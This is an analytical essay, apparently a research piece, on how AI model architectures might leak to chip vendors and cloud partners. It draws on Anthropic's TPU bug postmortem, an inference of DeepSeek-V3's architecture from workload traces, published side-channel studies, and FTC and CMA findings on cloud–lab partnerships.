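Engineers struggled to pin down the fault because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company undid the change for all three models, then switched to an exact version of the operation, which was slightly less efficient.

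Anthropic gave the Google engineers who had developed the operation a reproducer, a short program that triggers the fault. The same program returned the right answer on ordinary processors, so Google could investigate the fault without running Claude. The reproducer may have included a few of Claude's real dimensions, since the fault depended on them, but it didn't need to include Claude's layers or its form of attention. Anthropic also published the reproducer, so Google gained no private information from it. The two companies may have exchanged more information while working together on the repair.

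A short reproducer isn't always possible. Roune, who led software for the third-generation TPU at Google, writes that a single bug in a large customer model can take weeks to diagnose. To diagnose such a bug, the vendor's engineers would probably need to see much more of the model.

Anthropic told the public several things about its systems in the postmortem:

- Claude runs on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and the models on TPUs that summer included Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.
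- Each model is too large for one chip and spans tens of chips or more.
- The software usually ignored tokens outside the top 99% or 99.9% of probability. Anthropic also printed pieces of the code.
- Separate servers were ready for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context of a million tokens, and follow-up messages tended to return to the server that had handled the first one.

These facts don't include the number of layers, the type of attention or whether Claude uses experts. Even "tens of chips" is a loose guide to size, since a lab may spread a model over extra chips to make it faster. Anthropic still treated the disclosure as exceptional, writing, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). Willison later described the postmortem as a hint at Anthropic's multi-chip strategy, which concerns its choice of hardware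 more than its models.

### Writing kernels or asking the vendor

Anthropic could send Google a small program because its own engineers had traced the fault to one operation. Tracing such faults takes expensive specialists, and Anthropic needs them for three kinds of chip. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, who works for a competitor, Google DeepMind, but raises a fair question about whether the flexibility of using several kinds of chip justifies the harm to development speed and customers.

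A lab that relies on the vendor's engineers saves some of that cost but reveals more information. The engineers would need at least the kernel and a trace, because a list of matrix sizes doesn't show how data moves between memory banks. Anthropic gained its 13% in attention by changing that movement. To fix delays between layers or between chips, the engineers would need most of the model's code.

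Even a lab with its own kernels doesn't hide its workloads entirely from the chip vendor. SemiAnalysis wrote in December 2025 that Amazon had until then optimized its software mainly for Anthropic and for Amazon's own model-rental service, which runs open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The open models' architectures are already public, but Amazon must have known something about Anthropic's workloads to optimize for them.

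Smaller companies can also write their own kernels. Decart, a startup that edits video in real time, built its whole model in NKI, and Diamant said that within three to four months Decart had used the chip more fully than he expected. AI is making kernels easier to write. AWS now publishes instructions that help AI agents write NKI code, and a lab with a strong coding model should need less help over time from a vendor's kernel engineers.

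### Open compilers and better tools

If a compiler's source code is public, a lab can look for a fault and sometimes repair it without telling the vendor. XLA's core is open source, but Google distributes the part that produces TPU instructions as a binary, which helps explain why Anthropic needed Google's engineers. Amazon has promised more openness for Trainium. Diamant announced in December 2025 that Amazon would publish the source of the NKI compiler, and SemiAnalysis described a later phase that would also cover the compiler for whole graphs.

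Amazon has also made Trainium easier to use without help. Researchers once had to add special commands throughout their PyTorch code to run it on the chip. Chen and Patel say that in theory most programs now need only one word changed, from "cuda" (Nvidia's software) to "neuron". They tested the new software on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and judged its detailed profiler far better than Nvidia's or AMD's. However, they hit a couple of bugs and consider the software far less mature than Nvidia's.

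These improvements matter most for training, because researchers try many architecture variants, while a lab serves customers with a few settled ones. Chen and Patel say that Trainium used to handle such experiments poorly. New variants combine operations in new ways, which makes compiler faults more likely. A research team's bug report could therefore describe a model that the lab is still deciding whether to build, making the report much more sensitive than one about a model already on sale.

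The vendor can prevent many of these reports by testing its software more thoroughly. Amazon devotes up to 80,000 processor cores to automated checks of Trainium's software, according to Chen and Patel. Roune describes a tool that turned each existing compiler test into about 20 by adding complications that shouldn't change the result. The tool found many bugs without using any customer's model. Roune also thinks that approximate top-k, which was new to XLA, hadn't been tested enough before Anthropic had problems with it.

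Better tools can also increase disclosure. Neuron Explorer runs in a web browser to make profiles easy to share, and a profile can include operation names and links to source code. An engineer in a hurry could easily send Amazon much more than the slow kernel. To prevent that, the lab has to trim the profile before sending it, which takes time while customers may be waiting for a fix.

### Encrypting a running job

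Some chips support confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a running job from the cloud company's software and staff. The processor encrypts data leaving a protected area. Before a lab sends its weights, it can demand a signed statement of which software is running, a check called attestation. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data-center GPUs since the H100. Data traveling between that chip and the main processor is encrypted. Data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted, but the hardware blocks access from outside.

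This can hide the weights, the users' prompts and the compiled program from a data center's administrators. The administrators still know how many chips the job occupies, when it is busy and how much power it draws. Encryption also leaves the length of a message unchanged unless the lab adds padding. If two chips running Llama-3-70B exchange one full-width list of 16-bit numbers per token, they send 16,384 bytes per token with or without encryption, so anyone who can count the bytes has a clue to the model's width.

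Confidential computing also makes debugging harder. Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in the protected mode because they could leak information about the job. Engineers who need a full profile have to switch to a development mode without the same protection. If they attach that profile to a bug report, the vendor can read it, no matter how well the lab encrypts the running model.

The protection is weaker against the chip's maker, which writes the chip's internal software and issues the keys behind attestation. If Anthropic used the protection on Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft couldn't easily get around it without Nvidia's help or a flaw in Nvidia's design. On Trainium, Amazon makes the chip and runs the data center, so Anthropic would be relying on Amazon for both.

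## Working out a model's architecture from its workload

A hardware partner usually receives facts that depend on a model's architecture, not a full description of it, and its engineers can try to infer the architecture from those facts. How much they can infer depends on how much detail they have. A lab might disclose only overall figures, such as how many weights the model has, how many it uses for each token and how much KV cache it needs. It might instead send a list of operations with their sizes but without names, or the full computation graph, which also shows how the operations connect.

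DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because it is a large mixture-of-experts model, the kind that new accelerators increasingly have to run, and its design is public. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly all the dimensions needed to check the arithmetic.

| What the partner receives | For DeepSeek-V3 | Architectures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ratios | 671 billion weights, 37 billion active per token, about 70 KB of cache per token | Very many |
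| Unlabelled list of operations | The exact size of every matrix multiplication, over 61 layers | A few |
| Computation graph | The same operations and every connection between them | One |

### What the overall ratios show

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. A chip designer who knew only these totals could be fairly sure that the model is a mixture of experts, since few other designs leave 94% of the weights unused for each token. But the designer couldn't tell how many experts it has. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token. If it had 512 experts of half the width and chose 16, both totals would be almost the same.

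Mistral Large 3, a French model, comes close to being a real example. Mistral AI says it has 675 billion weights, 41 billion of them active. ApX, a website that catalogs models, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the same as DeepSeek-V3. But Mistral Large 3 has only 128 experts, each twice as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, and uses 4 of them at a time. Nvidia also gives the number of experts as 128. An engineer who knew only the totals, the width and the number of layers could easily mistake one model for the other.

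The size of the KV cache can be just as ambiguous. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 327,680 bytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. Meta's Llama-3-70B has the same figure. Both store 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, and so does Mixtral-8x22B, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference*, even though only Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model.

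Computation figures also give only a rough estimate of a model's active size. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so an outsider can estimate the number of active weights by dividing the operations per token by six. For the four models whose training computation Zhao and colleagues list, these estimates range from 9% too low to 23% too high, partly because attention does some arithmetic that doesn't involve weights.

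Each additional ratio rules out some candidates, though. Zhao and colleagues estimate network traffic by assuming that, for each unit of the model's width, a chip sends one byte to each expert and gets two back. DeepSeek-V3 uses nine experts per token (eight selected for that token and one shared by all tokens), so it would move about 194,000 bytes per token in each layer that has experts. Mistral Large 3 uses five and would move about 108,000. A partner designing the network needs this figure, which distinguishes two models of nearly the same size.

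DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up about 70 KB per token, less than a quarter of the figure for Qwen-2.5-72B, a much smaller model. This suggests that DeepSeek-V3 uses compressed attention, which stores a short summary for each token instead of separate results for each attention head. The small cache doesn't prove this, because a 68-layer model with ordinary shared heads could have almost the same figure if only 17 of its layers attended to the whole text, at 4,096 bytes each. Many models now mix such layers with ones that attend to only part of the text. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes an open model, released by Marin in November 2026, that attends to the full text in every fourth layer.

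Sharing an exact figure can reveal more than the sender intends. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70,272 bytes per token, which is 2⁷ × 3² × 61. Engineers rarely choose a memory size that is a multiple of 61, but they do choose layer counts like 61. If every layer stores the same amount, the model probably has 61 layers, or possibly 122. The layer count can't be inferred this way from the rounded figure of 70 KB.

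### What a list of operations shows

Suppose the partner has a list of DeepSeek-V3's matrix multiplications, with their sizes but no names. The table shows the entries one layer would add to the list for one token, and what an experienced engineer would probably conclude from them.

| Size of the weight matrix | Times used | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 7,168 × 1,536, then 1,536 × 24,576 | 1 | The layer compresses its attention queries, then expands them for 128 heads |
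| 7,168 × 576 | 1 | This produces the 576 numbers that the layer caches |
| 512 × 32,768 | 1 | The layer expands 512 of those numbers for the 128 heads |
| 16,384 × 7,168 | 1 | This returns attention's result to the model's normal width |
| 7,168 × 256 | 1 | The layer scores 256 experts |
| 7,168 × 2,048 twice, then 2,048 × 7,168 | 9 | The token passes through nine experts |

The engineer could start from the number 7,168, which appears at the beginning or end of nearly every stage and must be the model's width. The list would show 58 layers with experts and three with one large block instead. In a batch of several tokens, one expert in each of the 58 layers would process every token while the others processed only some, so the engineer could also tell that this expert is shared.

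The sizes then give the number of weights. An expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, which makes 44.0 million weights. There are 257 experts in each of 58 layers, and the rest of the model is small by comparison:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 44.04 million × 257 × 58 | 656.5 billion |
| Attention | 187.1 million × 61 | 11.4 billion |
| Vocabulary | 7,168 × about 128,000 tokens × 2 tables | 1.8 billion |
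| Everything else, mainly the three layers without experts | Remainder | 1.3 billion |
| Total | | 671 billion |

Experts make up 98% of the model's weights. The same method gives the number of active weights. Nine experts in each of 58 layers have 23.0 billion weights in total, and the other parts of the model bring the active total to about 37 billion, the figure DeepSeek reports.

The list also shows that the model doesn't use ordinary attention. Each layer caches 576 numbers of two bytes each, which comes to 70,272 bytes across 61 layers and matches the figure from Zhao and colleagues. Ordinary attention stores two lists of numbers for each head, so with heads of size 128, the number of cached values would be a multiple of 256, and 576 isn't. The next matrix expands 512 of the cached numbers to 32,768, a step that ordinary attention doesn't need.

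The best measurement of how few designs fit a given workload comes from older work on image recognition. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) assumes that an attacker can run a program on the same processor as someone else's neural network and can study the software libraries it uses. The attack revealed how many matrix multiplications the network performed and roughly how large each one was. For VGG-16, a network with 16 layers, this cut the number of plausible designs from more than 4 × 10^35 to 16. For ResNet-50, which has connections that skip over layers, the number fell from more than 5.8 × 10^46 to 512. With a different mathematical library, 64 designs were left for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50.

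Some of these remaining designs differ in ways that don't affect the matrices. For example, a network can shrink an image with a separate step or by moving its filters further each time, and the matrix sizes are the same either way. Other designs remained because Yan and colleagues could measure some sizes only as a range. A chip partner with an exact list of sizes wouldn't have that problem.

A list from DeepSeek-V3 would leave similar gaps. Some language models pass the result of attention to the next stage, while others give both stages the same input. The matrix sizes are the same either way. Sizes also don't show which function the router uses to choose experts from its scores, or which function each expert applies between its matrices. If each of these three questions had two plausible answers, eight architectures would fit the list. Timing and knowledge of common designs would probably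 eliminate most of them. Yan and colleagues, for example, found skipped connections partly from unusually long pauses between multiplications.

A real trace is messier than the table. In training, DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 GPUs and put different layers on different GPUs. A trace from one GPU would therefore contain only some of the layers and four routed experts from each, although the multiplication that scores the experts would still show that there are 256. When it serves users, DeepSeek works on two batches at once, so that one can compute while the other's data travels between chips. The trace would mix the two batches' operations together. Software can also merge several steps into one kernel or rearrange the attention calculation to save time. These complications would slow down an engineer who knows the hardware well, but the sizes would still be in the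 trace. DeepSeek has published profiling data from its own systems, so anyone can try to work them out.

### What the computation graph adds

The graph fills the remaining gaps because it shows where each operation's result goes. An engineer can see whether attention and the experts run in sequence, where connections skip a stage, and which function follows each matrix multiplication. The same calculation can be written as several different graphs, but they all describe one architecture.

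A graph can contain signs of how the lab trained the model. DeepSeek-V3's router adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when it chooses experts, then leaves it out when it combines their results. An engineer who noticed this could guess the adjustment's purpose. During training, DeepSeek lowered it for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones, which balanced the load without distorting what the model learned. The graph would not show how fast DeepSeek changed the adjustments, or that it stopped changing them for the last 500 billion tokens.

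Even a perfect computation graph doesn't completely identify a model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, behaves differently from DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek trained it further, but the two have the same architecture, so someone with both graphs could not tell which model was which.

### What stays hidden

A trace of a running model normally records sizes, order and timing but not the numbers themselves. For DeepSeek-V3, it would leave out most of what made the model good:

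- **Weights.** The trace shows where the 671 billion weights go but not their values.
- **Data.** DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Compared with its previous model, it used a higher proportion of mathematics and programming and covered more languages.
- **Objectives.** The model learned to predict the next token and also the one after it. The second prediction counted for 0.3 in the training score at first, then 0.1 after 10 trillion tokens.
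- **Learning schedule.** DeepSeek raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps. It held that rate for 10 trillion tokens and then reduced it in stages.
- **Reasons.** The trace shows what DeepSeek chose but not what it tried and rejected.

Those reasons can be expensive to discover. To test the second prediction, DeepSeek trained two versions of a 229-billion-parameter model on 540 billion tokens each. The version with the second prediction scored higher on HumanEval, a programming test (53.7 against 44.5), but slightly lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A partner who saw the second prediction in a trace would know that DeepSeek had kept it, but not how much it helped or on which tasks. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million excludes such experiments.

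A trace of a training run reveals somewhat more than a trace of a finished model. It shows the number formats, the length of the training texts and how many the model processes at once. For DeepSeek, it would also show that last number rising from 3,072 to 15,360 over roughly the first two days. The pattern of small operations that updates the weights could reveal the training algorithm. But the learning rate is just a number that the chip multiplies by, so a record of sizes and timings doesn't include it. The record also doesn't show where the data came from.

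### Reconstruction without the lab's help

Researchers have also tried to recover this kind of information without receiving anything from the model's owner. They found that physical signals can contain a lot of it, though the results depend heavily on the conditions.

Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, assumed an attacker who rents one part of a GPU while the victim uses another. The attacker needs no special permissions and can read only the GPU's power and temperature, about seven times a second. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested public language and vision models, as well as small ones they built themselves. They identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and its numbers of layers and attention heads with 100% accuracy.

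The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the classifier only had to recognize configurations from its training data. The researchers recorded each model many times and trained the classifier on most of the recordings. The largest language models in their list have about 3 billion weights and fit on one GPU. A new model with hundreds of billions of weights, spread over many chips, wouldn't match any recording.

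A large AI lab is also unlikely to share a GPU with another customer. But the owner of its data center can collect the same kind of readings, and could plausibly use this method to tell which of several known models the lab is running. Nvidia told the researchers that customers with sensitive work should turn such readings off.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes electromagnetic signals as a source of information about a model's layers and activation functions. A list of matrix sizes doesn't include the activation functions, which a model applies between its matrices.

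Weights are much harder to recover than architecture. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed an electromagnetic probe directly over the chip of a small Nvidia computer and extracted weights from a two-layer image network, assuming that the attacker knew the network's inputs. They also detected signals a meter away, through glass, from a GPU running a language model, but they call this part of the work exploratory. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people think. A frontier lab can therefore reasonably treat its weights as a separate secret that doesn't automatically leak with the architecture.

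Some architectural information can leak without any access to the hardware. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to recover a model's width using only its public API, with no prior knowledge of its weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite the method as having worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT. For DeepSeek-V3, it would give the exact width, 7,168, but nothing about the layers or experts. The method also depends on how much detail the API returns about the model's scores for each possible token, which the provider can restrict.

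A chip partner may simply receive facts that all these researchers had to work hard to get. Yan and colleagues had to run a program on the right processor to estimate matrix sizes, while a vendor's engineer can read them from a profile that the lab sends with a support request.

### The finished chip as evidence

A published chip specification reveals much less about a model than a trace does. OpenAI described the Jalapeño chip in detail at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, but outsiders learned very little about OpenAI's models. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, concluded from OpenAI's patents that the chip keeps weights in place in a grid of arithmetic units while other data flows past them. Google's TPU works similarly, and the arrangement suits almost any language model.

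Memory sets only a loose upper limit on model size. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates the largest practical models for several Nvidia systems, assuming that weights fill half the memory. On the same assumption, a rack of 128 Jalapeños could hold a model with about 30 trillion 4-bit weights. OpenAI may not have a model that large because, as Nesov points out, a lab may lack the computing power to train the largest model its hardware could run. Nesov uses training compute as well as memory to estimate that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion weights.

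Published speeds also give an upper limit on a model's active weights. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers demonstrated an internal model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, generating a token every 1.2 milliseconds. One Jalapeño can read 18.5 gigabytes in that time, or 37 billion 4-bit weights. If the model produces one token per step, it can't have more active weights than the chips can read between tokens, which is 37 billion on one chip, about 300 billion on eight chips, or 4.7 trillion on a full rack. This range is so wide that we can infer almost nothing about the number of active weights without knowing how many chips the model ran on.

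An outsider can test the same method on DeepSeek-R1, which is known to have 37 billion active weights. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's shortest time per token for this model is 1.43 milliseconds. If that took eight chips, the method gives an upper limit of about 350 billion active weights, nearly ten times the true figure. The limit is so high because delays between chips take up much of the time, so the chips read far less than they could. Speed is a poor guide to total size as well, since Kimi K2.5 took 1.44 milliseconds despite having about 50% more total weights than DeepSeek-R1.

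A better clue may be the speed limit in OpenAI's slides based on memory bandwidth alone, which ServeTheHome reports as 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second per user on 128 chips. Together, those chips can read about 2 petabytes a second, so each step would read 1 to 2 terabytes. That could be 2 to 4 trillion 4-bit weights, or fewer weights and a lot of KV cache. OpenAI may have based the calculation on a real model or just on a convenient example.

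The slides also describe how OpenAI expects to serve its models. A small draft model proposes several tokens, then the large model checks them together, with bursts of network traffic between experts. The traffic between experts strongly suggests that OpenAI plans to run mixture-of-experts models on the chip, but a competitor would have guessed this because the largest open models use experts too. OpenAI also reports a larger advantage on its own frontier models than on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights. This hints that some of OpenAI's models are larger than Kimi K2.5, or at least more demanding to run.

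A chip feature is good evidence about a particular model only if the designers would have left it out for other models. OpenAI said in June that it had designed Jalapeño "to work with all LLMs", and the features it has described since then are consistent with that, because any large language model benefits from fast memory, 4-bit arithmetic and a large network. Jalapeño also handles small matrices efficiently, so outsiders can't assume that the dimensions of OpenAI's models match a particular grid size. The chip's specification would have revealed much more if it had run well only with, say, 256 experts.

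Competitors can't easily learn more by testing the chip themselves. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI has no plans to sell it. Even a competitor who obtained one would lack the software, and OpenAI says each new family of models still needs its own kernels and optimizations.

The most specific clue in August about OpenAI's models came from that software. Shan and colleagues reported that it had no kernels for DeepSeek's compressed attention before the benchmark. OpenAI already had at least one of its own models running on Jalapeño by June, so that model probably uses a different kind of attention.

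## What partners have learned and who else could learn it

An engineer with a complete list of a model's operations could work out most of its architecture, but chip partners may not have received such a list. AI labs and their partners say little publicly about what they exchange. The best evidence comes from a US regulator that could demand their internal documents.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

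The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law in the United States. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents what its staff learned from information the companies supplied up to September 2024.

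In its orders, the agency asked for the partnership agreements, evidence of how much the partners influenced each other, the subjects and dates of their regular meetings, and what senior managers had written about competition. It didn't ask specifically about model architecture, and it mentioned chips only in a list of products whose markets interested it. Staff weren't trying to trace how details of a lab's architecture might reach a chip designer, so they could easily have missed it.

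The published version also leaves out a lot because the FTC had to protect trade secrets. Staff blacked out many quotes and usually wrote about "one CSP" (a cloud service provider) or "at least one" partnership, so readers often can't tell whether a finding concerns Microsoft, Amazon or Google. In one passage, staff wrote that the cloud companies had gained non-public insights into what the most advanced AI systems need, but the example that follows is blacked out.

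The study also predates the announcement of OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom, and the FTC sent no orders to Broadcom or Nvidia.

### What the cloud companies received

Some of the FTC's findings describe things that happened, while others describe contractual rights, early proposals or one company's hopes. The table separates them.

| Subject | What staff reported as in place | What was only planned, proposed or hoped for |
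|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip co-design, which one participant estimated had improved performance for the price | Making sure a major lab didn't train only on a competitor's chips |
| Employees | An arrangement to exchange employees in at least one partnership | Senior engineers helping to research new model architectures |
| Model technology | Access to some core technology in more than one partnership | Sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights" |
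| Model outputs | Access to a partner's outputs for at least one cloud company | Using those outputs to train the cloud company's own models |
| Infrastructure | Insight into a lab's needs for several years ahead | A stronger market position for the cloud company's chips and data centers |
| Business data | A lab's customer counts and weekly revenue trends | |

The study gives very little detail about what the partners exchanged to design chips. Staff wrote that the labs tested the cloud companies' chips and gave feedback, and listed "confidential chip co-design" among the things the partners shared. But feedback could be anything from a request for more memory bandwidth to the exact size of every matrix in a model.

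Staff did quote a public statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about Microsoft's AI chip, Maia. Altman said that Microsoft had shared its designs and that the two companies had refined the chip and tested it with OpenAI's models. By this account, Microsoft disclosed information to OpenAI first. Microsoft could have learned from the tests which operations the models run, but that depends on who ran the tests and who saw the results, which Altman didn't explain.

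The finding that seems most relevant to architecture is that the partnerships would give cloud companies direct access to "cutting-edge model specifications". In a footnote, staff defined specifications as descriptions and requirements for a software product and gave the example of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Such a document wouldn't help anyone design a chip. The term may also cover architectural details such as layers and experts, but the published text doesn't establish that.

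More importantly, staff reported that more than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the labs' core technologies. Staff described these technologies, which include AI models, training methods and source code, as valuable property of the labs. A company that has a model's source code can read the architecture directly instead of reconstructing it from memory traffic or a trace, so limiting what the chip team sees would do little to keep the architecture from that company.

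### Embedded engineers

An embedded engineer is an employee of one partner who works inside the other partner's teams. The FTC found that at least one partnership provided for embedded employees, who could develop products with the other partner and spend most of their time working with it. One respondent called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property.

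This is probably the study's most important finding for co-design, although staff didn't say whether any of these employees worked on chips. An engineer who attends the lab's meetings for several months could learn things that no trace contains, such as which designs the researchers rejected and what they plan to try next. Trimming the profiles sent to a vendor achieves little if its engineer already works beside the people who wrote the code.

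In another document, a company expressed an interest in having senior data scientists and engineers work with the partner to speed up inference, improve fine-tuning, support training and research new model architectures. This is the study's clearest link between a partner's employees and model architecture, but the published text doesn't show whether the work happened.

The labs also met regularly with their cloud partners to fix technical problems that were blocking their work. These meetings needn't reveal much. For example, a short program that Google could run without Claude was enough to reproduce Anthropic's TPU compiler fault.

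### Forecasts of what a lab will need

One cloud company wrote that its partnership with an AI lab gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It expected that working closely with the lab would make its chips, networks and data centers more competitive.

The quote is good evidence that a cloud company valued a lab's plans partly for the sake of its own hardware, but it doesn't show how detailed the plans were. A partner could learn the basic shape of a lab's models from a forecast of context lengths and active weights, but would learn little about them from a forecast of how many chips and how much electricity the lab will need.

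### What the commissioners disputed

All five FTC commissioners voted to let staff issue the study, but two objected to part of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because the study shed light on partnerships that Congress and the public ought to understand. He dissented from the study's fifth section, on how the partnerships might affect competition, because he thought a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

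In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns and also dissented from the fifth section. She still thought the study gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than the public had before. The two commissioners joined each other's statements.

Neither of them disputed the factual account in the fourth section, which covers embedded engineers, model specifications, infrastructure forecasts and plans for joint chip development. The disputed section contains the study's most direct list of what the partners shared: AI models, development methods, confidential chip co-design and suggestions for improving products. That list mostly restates the fourth section. The disputed section also claims, more speculatively, that cloud companies could use the information to build competing products, but staff wrote that judging the effect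 on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

### The UK's investigations

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to decide whether any counted as a merger it could review. That depends partly on whether one company controls or influences another, so the CMA didn't need to decide what the cloud companies had learned about the labs' models.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) confirms that the two companies had committed to work together on future Trainium chips and on Inferentia, an older line of Amazon inference chips. The CMA made no finding about the chip work. It closed the case because Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply was too small.

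The Google case offers a little more evidence. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Anthropic used TPUs to serve Claude, but doesn't list joint chip design among the main elements of the partnership. The CMA reviewed many of the companies' internal documents and found "significant levels of contact". Most of it was technical and concerned the agreements under which Google supplied computing and distributed Claude. This reassured the CMA that Google didn't have material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy. It is weaker evidence that Claude's architecture stayed secret from Google, because information about an architecture would most likely pass through technical contact.

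Microsoft had much broader rights. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, including for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also had to disclose information to Microsoft, but the CMA blacked out what it was. The two companies had worked together on AI supercomputers, but the decision doesn't discuss the design of Maia.

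### To the partner's own model developers

A partner that learns something about a lab's architecture could pass that information on in several ways. The most obvious recipient is the partner's own AI team, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all develop models.

The FTC found clear evidence that cloud companies had a motive to learn from their AI partners. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. A document described partnering as a quicker way to learn the "art" of refining models. One respondent worried about cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

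There is much less evidence of what partners did with this information. FTC staff documented access and intent, but no case in which a chip team gave a lab's architecture to colleagues building a competing model. Their study listed how cloud companies share information between their AI, investment and cloud teams as a question for future work.

Microsoft may not need its chip team to learn about OpenAI's model architecture. Under revised terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's model architecture, weights and inference code. This is strong public evidence that a partner can be entitled to a lab's architecture, but the entitlement comes from a license. The announcement doesn't show whether Microsoft has used the architecture in its own models.

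Amazon's Ergo, which Amazon designed alongside a chip after years of working with Anthropic, has the same expert counts as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek published that model in 2024, so Amazon could have copied the counts from a public paper rather than learned them from Anthropic. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's architecture, so outsiders can't check whether other parts of Ergo resemble it.

### To the supplier's other customers

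Broadcom supplies Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could carry information between three rival labs without having a leading model of its own.

Broadcom probably knows far more about these companies' chips than about their models, since physical design requires little knowledge of a model. But its engineers need to know the network's speed and how many chips it connects. OpenAI published those details in August 2026, about nine months after tape-out, so Broadcom had them long before OpenAI's competitors did. The details would have given another lab a useful hint about how OpenAI planned to split its models across chips, though not about the models' dimensions.

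An engineer could pass on such a hint without copying any files, because someone who has learned that one customer needs a fast network within groups of 128 chips will find it hard to forget this when advising the next. Broadcom's work for several rival labs is well documented, but there is no well-known case of it passing one lab's plans to another.

An older dispute in the phone industry shows how such a leak might work. In 2018 Qualcomm alleged that Apple, which was buying modems from both Qualcomm and Intel, had given Qualcomm's confidential source code and tools to Intel engineers to help them improve a competing modem chip. Apple and Qualcomm settled all their lawsuits in 2019, so no court ruled on the allegation. In that case a customer allegedly carried information between suppliers, whereas AI labs have to worry about a supplier carrying it between customers.

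A supplier can also let others benefit from a lab's information by offering them the chip, as Amazon does with Trainium. Amazon's other customers get hardware that suits some of Claude's requirements, but they don't learn Claude's architecture.

### Through staff who change employers

People with detailed knowledge of models regularly move to companies that also make chips. The FTC described three examples from 2024:

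- The chief executive of Inflection, an AI startup, became head of Microsoft's AI division in March.
- The chief executive of Adept, another startup, joined Amazon in June to lead one of its AI units.
- The chief executive of Character.AI, which makes chatbots, went to Google in August and became one of three leaders of its work on Gemini.

These moves are well documented, but they weren't leaks. Google and Amazon, for example, reportedly licensed the startups' technology as part of the deals. The deals show that a large company can buy this knowledge openly and hire the people who understand the reasons behind a design.

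A much larger move of staff nearly happened in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft said it had hired him and would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him. According to the CMA, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman within days. If the employees had left, Microsoft would have learned far more about OpenAI's models than it could have from any chip project.

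Chip designers change employers too. Richard Ho worked on Google's TPU before leading OpenAI's hardware team. Jonathan Ross, who helped start the TPU project, founded the chip company Groq and then joined Nvidia after it licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Engineers like these mostly take general knowledge of chip design with them. But an engineer who had recently sized a chip for a lab's next model would probably remember roughly how large that model was supposed to be.

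Some moves between labs have led to lawsuits. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok models. The case shows that labs take this risk seriously, but the alleged leak came from inside a lab and did not involve chip co-design.

### Through theft

The clearest criminal case involving AI chips is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to prosecutors, Ding copied material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, starting in May 2022. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese technology company and founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven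 counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

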